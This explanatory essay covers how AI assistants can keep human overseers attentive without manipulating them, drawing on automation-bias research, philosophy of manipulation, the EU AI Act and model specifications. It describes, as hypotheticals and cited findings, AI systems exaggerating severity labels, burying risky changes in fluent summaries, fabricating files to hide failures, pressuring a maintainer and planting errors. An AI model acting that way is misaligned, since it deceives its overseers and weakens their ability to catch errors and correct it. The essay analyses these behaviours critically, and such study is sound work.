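# How AI Assistants Can Keep Human Overseers Attentive Without Manipulating Them

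## Why people stop paying attention to automated work

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when needed, to reduce its risks in a particular task. A radiologist who checks the findings of an image-reading program does this, and so does a programmer who approves the commands that a coding assistant proposes to run. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe.

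Here, an assistant is an AI system that does work for people, and an agent is an assistant that takes many steps on its own. Its overseer is often the person who asked for the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stress in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users pursue their own goals while also giving permissions, checking accuracy and trying to foresee what each step might break.

People overseeing an AI assistant tend to check less as it proves reliable, and some of the errors they then miss are serious. The assistant can affect how closely they check through its choices about which risks to mention, when to ask permission and how to report. Attention-sustaining behaviour is anything the assistant does that makes its overseer look, look longer or look in a particular place. Some of this behaviour helps the overseer do the job, but some of it is a false alarm or worse.

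### The terms

Researchers in aviation, medicine and industrial control named most of these problems long before anyone had an AI assistant to supervise.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | A person responsible for checking, approving, correcting or stopping an AI assistant's work | An accountant signs off the invoices that an assistant has matched to payments |
| Vigilance decrement | The fall in detection as a person keeps watching for rare events | A guard spots an intruder on camera early in the shift and misses one two hours later |
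| Complacency | Checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant | A nurse stops comparing the pump's dose with the prescription after months without a mismatch |
| Automation bias | Accepting a system's output over other evidence, even when it is wrong | A driver follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign |
| Habituation | A weakening response to something that recurs without consequence | An office worker closes a cookie banner without seeing it |
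| Approval fatigue | Approving requests without reading them after many harmless ones | A programmer accepts the fortieth command of the afternoon, which deletes a folder |
| Alarm fatigue | Slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after many that were false or unimportant | Ward staff leave a monitor beeping because the last thirty beeps meant a loose sensor |

The terms overlap. Approval fatigue and alarm fatigue, for example, both involve habituation, to requests and to alarms respectively. But the vigilance decrement needs only time on watch, while complacency develops from the automation's good record. A rest may therefore restore a tired watcher, but it won't give someone who has concluded that there is nothing to see a reason to look.

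### How a good record leads to a missed error

Staying attentive is hard even for people who have no opinion about the machine they are watching. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) looks back on the 1948 study that made this a research subject. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps for two hours and respond when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. After the first half-hour they missed more of the double jumps, although the task had not changed.

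Mackworth's clock task was very simple. Critics of the later laboratory work pointed out that close simulations of radar and sonar search commonly showed no such drop in performance over a two-hour watch. Mackworth's result therefore applies better to someone watching an agent's scrolling log than to someone reading and questioning its code.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied the finding to process plants and cockpits. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. That claim is stronger than the mixed evidence from realistic tasks supports, but the paper's larger argument does not depend on the half-hour figure. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. The operator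 then has to judge a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than the operator. Plants required operators to log readings to make them look, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An assistant's long record of good work gives people another reason to stop checking. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each piece of work and catches every error. If one piece in 20 contains an error, the reviewer finds one every 200 minutes, or about two in a working day. If the assistant improves to one in 500, the reviewer finds one every 5,000 minutes, which is more than two working weeks of full-time reviewing. Checks then find errors so rarely that other work seems like a better use of the time. But an overseer who stops reading the work will miss silent defects, which are errors that pass the visible checks and turn up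 only through reading, reasoning or further testing. Because the overseer doesn't see these errors, the assistant looks more reliable than it is.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the empirical studies and found that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A user who is also the overseer is nearly always in that situation. Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias led people both to miss problems that the system had not pointed out and to follow wrong advice, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that attention plays a central part in both. If they are right,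 a line of text telling users to double-check the output will do little.

Overseers who check less then lose the skill and the knowledge of the current situation that they need to check well. Bainbridge argued that skill fades with disuse because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, so a once-expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when the system fails. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. Monitoring also leaves operators knowing less about the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over at once doesn't have that time and has to make decisions with minimal information.

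Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents. They describe experienced developers who assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct once it passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of individual parts). These shortcuts save time but miss the defects that tests do not cover. The evidence is newer and more uneven than the evidence on older automation. Some of it is developers' own accounts of how dull supervising has become, and some comes from an EEG study of people writing essays with a language model, which did not measure whether anyone caught an error.

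Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to calibrate their trust in search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that keeping track of a plan while it runs is more demanding than judging a page. This answers the comparison with search engines, but people might still learn which of an agent's actions are worth checking.

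A more reliable assistant may be no safer if its overseer stops checking its work. Suppose an assistant makes an error in 5% of its tasks, and its overseer notices and stops 90% of those errors. Out of 1,000 tasks, 50 contain errors and five get through. If the assistant becomes ten times as reliable and the overseer, reassured, stops checking, only five tasks contain errors, but all five get through. The overseer has gained free time but is less ready than before to deal with the consequences.

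### When checking less is sensible

People often use an assistant to free up time. Checking its work is worthwhile when the chance of an error, times the chance of catching it, times the damage it would do, exceeds the effort of checking. If one task in 500 contains an error, and a ten-minute check catches 80% of errors, checking is worthwhile only when an error would take more than about 104 hours to fix. Leaving an internal note unread is ordinary delegation, because a clumsy sentence would do far less damage than that. A command that could erase a customer database is worth checking, because the damage could take far longer to repair.

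Checking everything can also be a poor way to oversee. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to find an AI system's mistakes in grading 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking where they knew the system was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. The findings come from design workshops with four small groups and are more about how the work felt than how many errors people caught, but the short time per answer makes the complaint plausible.

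In a lapse, by contrast, the overseer checks less than they would endorse if they clearly understood what they were skipping, how often the assistant errs and how much harm an error would do. For example, a developer might decide on Monday to skim the assistant's changes to test data and read every change to the payment code, but by Friday be approving payment code without reading it. The developer would defend the decision to skim test data, but never decided to stop reading payment code and would be uncomfortable to see that practice written down.

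Outcomes are a poor guide to whether an overseer has sensibly chosen to check less or has lapsed. A sensible overseer will sometimes miss an error in work that wasn't worth checking, and a lapse can go on for months without causing harm. The assistant designer's aim is to help overseers give the amount of attention they would endorse, which is usually much less than their full attention.

### What European law asks for

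Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, whose current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, providers must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

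As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets two start dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Most high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Software development is not among the listed uses, so Article 14 does not cover an ordinary coding assistant.

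The awareness duty is the weakest part. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds it difficult to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments also suggest the duty is weak, since people instructed about automation bias still showed it. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own conduct (which fatigue can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 covers power and knowledge in some detail, but its list of what overseers must be able to do leaves out the time they have and their reasons to care. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack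 the means to do it.

### Who gains from an alert overseer

Whether an assistant helps its overseer stay alert depends a good deal on what its developers reward. A coding agent might make routine changes to 29 files and, in a thirtieth, shorten how long a company keeps customer backups, without being able to test the effect.

An assistant whose reward depends on the work being right benefits from an alert overseer, who catches errors the assistant missed. It does best to put the backup change at the top of its report, state plainly that the change is untested, and let the overseer skim the rest. It gains nothing from drawing attention to the routine files, because that would leave the overseer less time for the backup change.

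An assistant rewarded for approvals benefits when its overseer is inattentive. It might now present the same 30 changes in a confident summary that mentions the backups somewhere in the middle. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could happen without any developer intending it. In their account, tired overseers approve whatever reads fluently, developers train the system on those approvals as signs of success, and it drifts towards smooth summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. They present this loop as a risk and have not observed the whole of it, but they cite evidence for parts of it. In some research, users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. In other work, agents hid their failures by fabricating files or quietly replacing sources they could not reach.

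An assistant rewarded for getting attention benefits from any trick that attracts it. If clicks, replies or minutes of review count as success, the assistant can score well by marking nine of the 30 files as urgent, eight of them for no reason. A team can easily create this incentive by accident, because rewarding attention looks like a cure for inattention. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking how long overseers spend on reviews and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise, but they warn that such measures are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A team that trained its assistant to lengthen review times would get longer reviews, but the overseer would also get a stream of empty warnings and eventually develop alarm fatigue.

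Real products mix these incentives. Mitchell and colleagues list task completion, user disapproval and other traces of user behaviour among the signals companies use to evaluate deployed agents, so the same assistant may face pressure to be right, to win approval and to attract attention. If it sends an urgent warning about the backups, the overseer cannot tell from the urgency which of these pressures produced it.

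## Telling honest ways of holding attention from manipulation

Even if the overseer knew what the assistant's developers had rewarded, they couldn't be sure whether to trust an urgent warning, because an assistant with every incentive to get the work right might still mislead its overseer for a good cause.

Suppose a code reviewer has approved nine changes in six minutes late in the afternoon. The tenth contains a fault that will send some customers the same email twice when the network is slow. The assistant raises a flag, which is a message that something may need the overseer's judgement. It has rated the fault "low" in its working notes, but it labels the flag "critical: possible data loss" because tired reviewers open critical flags. The reviewer becomes alert, reads the whole change and fixes the fault, all in ten minutes, and may well be glad afterwards.

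### Four accounts of manipulation

Manipulation, roughly, is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. Philosophers usually contrast it with both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what sets it apart. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, last revised March 2026), reviews the main accounts. Most of these accounts imply that the exaggerated flag is manipulative, though for different reasons.

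Massimo Renzo treats manipulation as interference with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, which includes getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. This fits the case of the tired reviewer, who had a good reason to read the tenth change, since the last nine had gone by in six minutes, but read it to prevent a data loss that was never likely. A narrower account says that manipulation bypasses the target's reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. That account excludes the exaggerated flag, because the reviewer reads the label and reasons sensibly from it, but it also excludes guilt trips and nagging, which most people would call manipulation. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad, since it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview.

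Noggle's own account from 1996 treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of certain standards. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to something less relevant to the choice at hand. The reviewer now has a false belief about data loss and more alarm than duplicate emails deserve. The effect on attention is less clear-cut. The false label moves the reviewer's attention closer to where it belongs if they should have been reading closely anyway, but further away if they put off a payment change to deal with the "critical" one.

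Defenders of the trickery account also disagree about whether the belief must actually be faulty or whether the influencer must only think it is. An assistant that sincerely overrates a risk might count as manipulative on the first version but merely mistaken on the second. Here the assistant had written "low" in its working notes, so the label is manipulative on both versions.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning that the target isn't aware of it and could not easily become aware. The reviewer can see the flag, but not that the assistant picked the label for its effect on tired people. Reading the code would expose the exaggeration, but only after the label had influenced the reviewer, who might take it for an honest error. The account has trouble with open influence. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how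 the law should define AI manipulation, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but gives guilt trips as a case where relying on it backfires.

The pressure account explains guilt trips better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug to stay on good terms with a doctor who has made it clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The doctor has said nothing false, and the patient could have refused, though awkwardly. The exaggerated flag involves little pressure of this kind. It would involve more if the assistant copied in the reviewer's manager, or if ignoring a critical flag went on the reviewer's record. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation relies on it.

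Noggle tried in 2025 to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that both induce mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work and sees a continuum with no clear boundary. Designers can proceed without an agreed definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes, defining manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem.

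### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

A person who exaggerates a warning usually knows they are doing it, but an AI system may learn to exaggerate without anyone having planned it, because exaggeration worked in training. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes manipulation along four axes.

A system has an incentive to influence a person if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Designers can find such incentives by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person's behaviour. For example, a label might lead the reviewer to read carefully and find a fault, which earns the system a reward. An honest label follows the same path, so the incentive alone doesn't show that the system is manipulating the reviewer. Designers can still use the diagram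 to see where exaggeration could increase reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest, for example, that training on human approval may explain why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong.

A system intends a behaviour, in their sense, if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition requires no claim about a mind. One sign of intent would be that the system adapts to maintain its influence. A team could give the assistant the duplicate-email fault twice, once with a fresh reviewer and once with a tired one. If the label rises from "low" to "critical" only for the tired reviewer, it depends on the reviewer's state rather than the fault. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in which an agent put deceptive pressure on a software maintainer.

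Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that when people know about an influence, it is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. The tired reviewer was neither persuaded nor coerced in this sense, because nobody had told them how the assistant chose its labels.

Harm is the only one of the four to which the assistant's good motive is very relevant. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. By that standard, the false label did no harm that afternoon. The harm comes later, as alarm fatigue, once the reviewer learns that "critical" can mean a duplicate email. Carroll and colleagues add that one could call even beneficial manipulation harmful, because it overrides people's autonomy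 or rational deliberation.

An assistant that simply uses whichever label gets opened most might pass the intent test, but it would still be manipulative on Michael Klenk's account. Klenk holds that a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them a reason to act. This account suits machine-learned behaviour well because it depends on what the method ignores and doesn't require a plan to deceive.

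### Five questions

These accounts yield five questions that a designer can ask about any attention-sustaining behaviour:

1. Is everything the assistant states or implies true?
2. Is the emphasis proportionate to the risk?
3. Would it still work if the overseer knew how and why the assistant did it?
4. Has the overseer agreed to it, or the deployer (the organisation that put the assistant to work)?
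5. Does it serve the overseer's task, or the assistant's reward or use?

The question about truth comes from the trickery account, and it covers implications because true statements can mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by talking about real recent crashes. An assistant could do the same by listing three real security failures in a software library without mentioning that they affected a version the company doesn't use.

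Emphasis has to match risk because overseers judge how much something matters from its colour, position, repetition and wording. Teams can make this match checkable by defining their labels. Without a definition, the assistant's developers can defend almost any use of a word like "critical". If "critical" means at least a one-in-ten chance of losing customer data, an auditor can review 50 critical flags and expect about five or more to have involved a real threat of loss.

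One test for hidden influence is whether a way of holding attention still works once the overseer knows why the assistant is using it. "Nobody has tested this on a slow network" passes, because the explanation is itself the reason to look. A severity label that rises with the reviewer's tiredness loses its force once the reviewer knows. It is better to announce the rule beforehand and see whether it still works than to ask people afterwards whether a system influenced them, since Carroll and colleagues warn that the question itself can prompt a yes. Passing this test is not enough, though, because guilt can survive disclosure: people often give way even when they know someone is trying to make them feel guilty.

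The overseer's agreement matters most when a behaviour burdens them, for example by taking up their time or preventing them from approving at once. An assistant doesn't need consent to show the riskiest change first. Carroll and colleagues mention a person who asks a recommender system to steer them towards learning more mathematics, and an overseer could likewise ask an assistant to slow them down before dangerous commands. A deployer can require overseers to spend extra working time, much as an employer can require a second signature, but an overseer should be deceived only if they have agreed to it themselves.

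Asking whose interests a behaviour serves is mainly a way to anticipate future problems. A true and proportionate flag is not manipulation just because it also makes people use the assistant more. But if a behaviour raises usage without helping the overseer, training the assistant to increase usage will keep strengthening that behaviour, whatever its designers intended.

A behaviour is unacceptable if it misleads the overseer or works only while the overseer doesn't understand it, unless the overseer agreed to it beforehand, as card players agree to bluffing when they sit down. A true message with too much emphasis needs toning down. If a behaviour is honest and open but burdensome, whether it is acceptable usually depends on whether the overseer has agreed to it.

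The exaggerated flag is false and out of proportion, and it works only if the reviewer doesn't know it is exaggerated. The reviewer might have agreed to be prompted to pay attention, but probably not to be given a false label. The flag does serve the task, but that good motive doesn't excuse its other faults. An honest assistant could have written: "You have approved nine changes in six minutes. This one alters how we resend emails, and nobody has tested it on a slow network. Some customers could get duplicates." That message would probably get the attention of fewer reviewers than the word "critical".

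### Twelve behaviours

| Behaviour | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stating uncertainty: "I have not tested this on a slow network" | Honest | It is true and gives a reason to look. The same disclaimer on every message would be out of proportion |
| Pointing to lines that nobody has reviewed | Honest | The overseer can check it against the review history |
| Putting the riskiest change first | Honest | The order follows the risk, and the assistant can state the rule |
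| Describing vividly what a failure would do | Honest if the likelihood comes with it | Vivid harm can make a remote risk feel close |
| Suggesting a break after many quick approvals | Honest if it rests on the record | The overseer can check a count of approvals but not a guess about their mood |
| Varying the format of flags | Depends on what the variation means | A new look for a new kind of risk informs people; an unexplained one suggests a difference that isn't there |
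| Asking a comprehension question before approval | Acceptable by agreement | It works in the open but takes time |
| Withholding a summary to force reading | Acceptable only if the overseer chose it | It takes away something that helps the overseer decide where to look |
| False urgency: "Approve within five minutes", with no deadline | Manipulative | It is untrue and discourages careful reading |
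| Guilt: "I put so much into this and you only skimmed it" | Manipulative | The feeling has no bearing on whether the work is correct |
| Flattery: "A reviewer as careful as you will want to see this" | Manipulative | Praise is no reason to read, and here it may be false |
| Deliberate small mistakes, left in to keep the overseer looking | Manipulative, unless part of an agreed test | The overseer takes the work for the assistant's best attempt |

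### The harder verdicts

There is a decent case for withholding a summary, since a fluent one lets a tired overseer approve work without opening the files. But an overseer facing 30 changed files may need the summary to decide which five to read properly. Without it, they may read the first five carefully and skim the rest, including the one that matters. An assistant that withholds the summary by pretending it isn't ready is also lying.

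Now suppose the overseer has chosen a setting that hides the summary until they open the payment files. The assistant withholds the same text for the same length of time, but this is acceptable because the overseer agreed to it. They should therefore be able to withdraw their agreement easily, for example when a website is down and the repair can't wait. A list of what to check that leaves out the assistant's conclusions would often achieve the same purpose without hiding anything the overseer needs.

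People stop noticing a box that is always yellow, and varying the colour would probably make some of them notice it again. But overseers read differences in format as information. If yesterday's flags were yellow and today's is red, a sensible person concludes that today's risk is greater. Random variation therefore implies something false unless the overseer knows it is random. Novelty may still catch the eye of overseers who know this, so the variation can work even when disclosed, but they can no longer sort flags at a glance. It is usually better to vary the content by naming what is particular to the change being flagged, so that new wording reflects new information.

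A comprehension question such as "Which customers would lose their backups if this went wrong?" still makes people think when they know its purpose. Asking "Are you sure you want to delete customers' backups?" would mislead overseers if the change only shortens how long the company keeps them. One question before a database migration is proportionate, but if the assistant asked one before every spelling correction, overseers would start clicking through without thinking. If a manager will see the answers, the overseer should know that before answering.

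Suggesting a break, which seems the kindest item in the table, can still be manipulative. The assistant could present a guess as an observation, as in "You seem exhausted", instead of giving a fact the overseer can check, such as "You have approved 40 requests in 20 minutes". It could also be selective about who gets the suggestion. If training rewards approvals, an assistant might learn to suggest breaks mostly to strict reviewers, because their replacements are more likely to approve its requests. Each suggestion would be true and polite, so the bias would only show up in a comparison across reviewers.

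The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even if they tell people nothing new. They can bring people's feelings into line with a risk they already accept. By the same reasoning, an assistant may describe a failure vividly, writing that 4,000 families would find their photographs gone, if failure would cause that. If the chance of failure is one in 100,000, the sentence needs to include that figure. Without it, the overseer may feel the loss strongly and not realize how unlikely it is.

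Planting small errors to keep a reviewer attentive can be legitimate as a test if the overseer has agreed to it and someone keeps a list of the errors and removes any that get through. An assistant that secretly makes mistakes to hold attention has none of these safeguards, so any mistake the reviewer misses ends up in the product. The mistakes also distort the reviewer's idea of how reliable the assistant is and where it goes wrong. When real errors are rare, an occasional misspelt variable would reward the reviewer for looking, but it would also train them to look for misspellings, when the errors that matter may be in the logic of code that looks immaculate.

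### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave. It asks Claude to avoid even white lies, along with false impressions created by technically true statements or selective framing. This rules out the exaggerated flag, even when the purpose is kind. Claude may not exploit psychological weaknesses, and may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic also offers a rule of thumb, close to the question about disclosure, that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable revealing how it is influencing someone.

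Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because they get value from it and not because they feel compelled to. A business that builds a product on Claude cannot instruct it to manipulate users against their interests, and Anthropic gives false urgency as an example. The phrase "against their interests" could by itself allow well-meant manipulation, but the ban on white lies rules out most of it.

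*Being Broadly Safe*, the safety chapter of Anthropic's constitution, sets a minimum standard for oversight. It explains that being overseeable means "not actively undermining appropriately sanctioned humans acting as a check on AI systems", and that this "does not mean blind obedience". An assistant could meet that standard even if its overseer were paying no attention. Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic adds that because Claude works so quickly and skilfully, it may need to take active steps to keep its work open to human oversight. Putting the untested backup change at the top of the report would be such a step.

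OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out red lines, including a promise not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the red lines unchanged. They concern what people do with the models more than how a model treats its own overseer, so the rules on honesty and objectives matter more here. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to optimising for benefit to the user and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The qualifier "non-beneficial" is sensible because a longer review is worthwhile if it catches an error.

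The October revision is organised around five values announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Under a new section on oversight, models should make their actions legible and flag any evidence that oversight is compromised. Arguably, 40 unread approvals in a row are such evidence.

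OpenAI also warns, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may suggest that a user will regret an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. This is a useful limit on the aim of helping overseers give the attention they would endorse. An assistant can tell reviewers that they are going faster than they said they wanted to, but it shouldn't frighten them because it has concluded that, on reflection, they would have wanted it to.

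Two details weaken the protection. OpenAI moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects down to a level users can override, so overseers may be able to switch off notices they need. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports an AI model's view that it changes little in practice. The second detail is that the Model Spec describes a goal, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so anyone judging an assistant still has to look at what it does.

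### If all design steers attention

A designer might object that the distinction is naive. A list has to have an order and a warning has to have a colour, so every interface steers attention and there is no neutral version to compare it with. Defenders of nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented, meant to improve what people choose) argue similarly. A surgeon has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear about survival.

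Noggle answers with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Jones is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. A rival for the job is in the same car, and Jones bumps the rival out of the door just as it closes. That bump isn't excused because some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, an assistant has to list 30 changed files in some order, but that doesn't excuse choosing the order that hides the backup change.

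The objection is correct that no order is neutral. Even alphabetical order, which looks impartial, puts the backup change wherever its file name happens to fall. But an order can pass the five questions without being neutral, as long as it reflects the risk and the assistant could explain it without spoiling the effect. The assistant could therefore list the riskiest changes first, but not the ones the overseer is least likely to question.

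A harder problem is that people weigh risks differently. Suppose one change has a 1% chance of causing 500 hours of repairs and another has a 30% chance of causing four. The expected repair time is five hours for the first and 1.2 for the second, but a reviewer with a product launch in an hour may reasonably care more about the second. The assistant has to use somebody's weights, so its designers should state whose they are and let the overseer change them. Some cases will still be doubtful, as we would expect from Cohen's continuum, but a made-up deadline is clearly manipulation.

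### When a lie would prevent a disaster

Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and presents this as hard to condemn. On one common view, the manipulation still counts against the act, but the lives saved outweigh it. Insisting on accuracy seems fussy if a false "critical" label would stop a tired reviewer from deleting a hospital's records.

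But if manipulation counts against an act even when it is justified, the assistant should prefer any other method that would work as well, and it usually has one. An agent about to run the command itself can wait, ask for a second person, or finish the safe parts of the job and leave the dangerous one until morning.

Besides, when a disaster is likely, the truth is alarming enough, as in "This deletes the only copy of the patient records." A lie adds the most alarm when the assistant thinks the danger is low, which is also when preventing a disaster is the weakest reason to lie.

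A lie might still work when the danger is real, another person is about to act, and an accurate critical flag has already failed. A human colleague who told one might deserve thanks. But a developer is choosing a policy for a very large number of cases. Suppose that one flag in 10,000 concerns a disaster that only a lie would prevent, and that the assistant is right 99% of the time about whether it is facing such a case. Over 10,000 flags, it would tell about 100 unnecessary lies along with the one that was needed.

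Protecting one hospital's records might justify 100 needless scares if overseers never found out about the lies. Once they do, they have reason to doubt every critical flag, so accurate warnings will fail more often, and such failures were supposed to be the reason for lying. Anthropic argues similarly in the constitution that Claude deals with so many people that a lie which looks right on one occasion can damage trust on all the others. Although the company generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules, it favours clear rules where errors are serious or individual judgement may not be robust enough. Both conditions apply when an assistant privately estimates that only a lie will work.

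If the lie worked, it would also hide that this reviewer no longer responds to accurate warnings. The hospital needs to know that, because the next dangerous command may come from a system that doesn't flag it.

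## Deciding when an assistant should interrupt

Overseers can also overlook an accurate warning because they have already received too many others. So even an assistant that never exaggerates has to decide which suspicions are worth an interruption before it knows whether they are right.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how people or machines decide whether something is present when the evidence is unclear. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) sets out the theory's four outcomes for automated alarms. When there is a real problem, the alarm can sound (a hit) or stay silent (a miss). When there is no problem, it can sound (a false alarm) or correctly stay silent.

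How often a detector misses problems or raises false alarms depends partly on its sensitivity, or how well it tells real problems from harmless events. It also depends on the threshold, or how suspicious something has to look before the alarm sounds. Suppose an assistant scores the danger of each planned action from 0 to 100. If it flags actions that score above 30 instead of above 60, it will catch more harmful actions but also flag more harmless ones. Reducing both misses and false alarms takes a more sensitive detector.

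The rarity of real problems also affects how often a flag is right. Suppose one in 200 of an agent's actions is harmful, and its detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 20,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 95 of them. But it also flags 995 of the 19,900 harmless actions, so its precision, the share of flags that point to a real problem, is only about 9%. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless actions, its precision would rise to about 49%.

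| Detector | Harmful actions flagged | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 5 | 995 | 9% |
| Original with a stricter threshold | 76 | 24 | About 100 | 43% |
| More sensitive | 95 | 5 | About 100 | 49% |

The figures for the stricter threshold assume that the danger scores of harmful and harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, a team that only raises the threshold gets most of the gain in precision but misses nearly five times as many harmful actions. To keep the misses at five, the team has to improve the detector, perhaps by having the assistant run more tests before it decides.

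### What an interruption is worth

Whether a flag is worth sending depends on the stakes as well as on precision. A warning that is right one time in ten may be welcome if it concerns a customer database but a nuisance if it concerns a typing error. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out when software should offer help without being asked. His test case was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email the user opened and estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule a meeting.

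LookOut could act or do nothing, and the user either wanted help or didn't, which again gives four outcomes. Horvitz assigned a value to each one and weighted it by its probability. Acting and doing nothing are equally good at a threshold probability, p\*, and the software should act only above it. Solving for the threshold gives:

p\* = C / (C + B)

Here C is how much worse it is to bother a user who doesn't want help than to leave them alone, and B is how much better it is to help a user who does want it than to do nothing. The threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted interruption is then more harmful, and it falls when a rushed user would lose more by not getting help. LookOut could also ask the user a question, which was usually the best choice at middling probabilities. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a 2026 theory of proactive AI systems,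 still treats this line of work as the closest earlier account of the interruption problem.

A flag differs from a calendar window in that it does no good unless the overseer stops the error. The calculation is therefore the same as for deciding whether work is worth checking, with the cost of interrupting in place of the effort of checking. An assistant should interrupt when

(chance of a problem) × (loss avoided) × (chance the overseer catches it) > cost of interrupting.

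The assistant should count only how much a flag raises the chance that the overseer catches the problem. If the overseer would find the problem in tonight's review anyway, flagging it now prevents only the damage that would happen before then.

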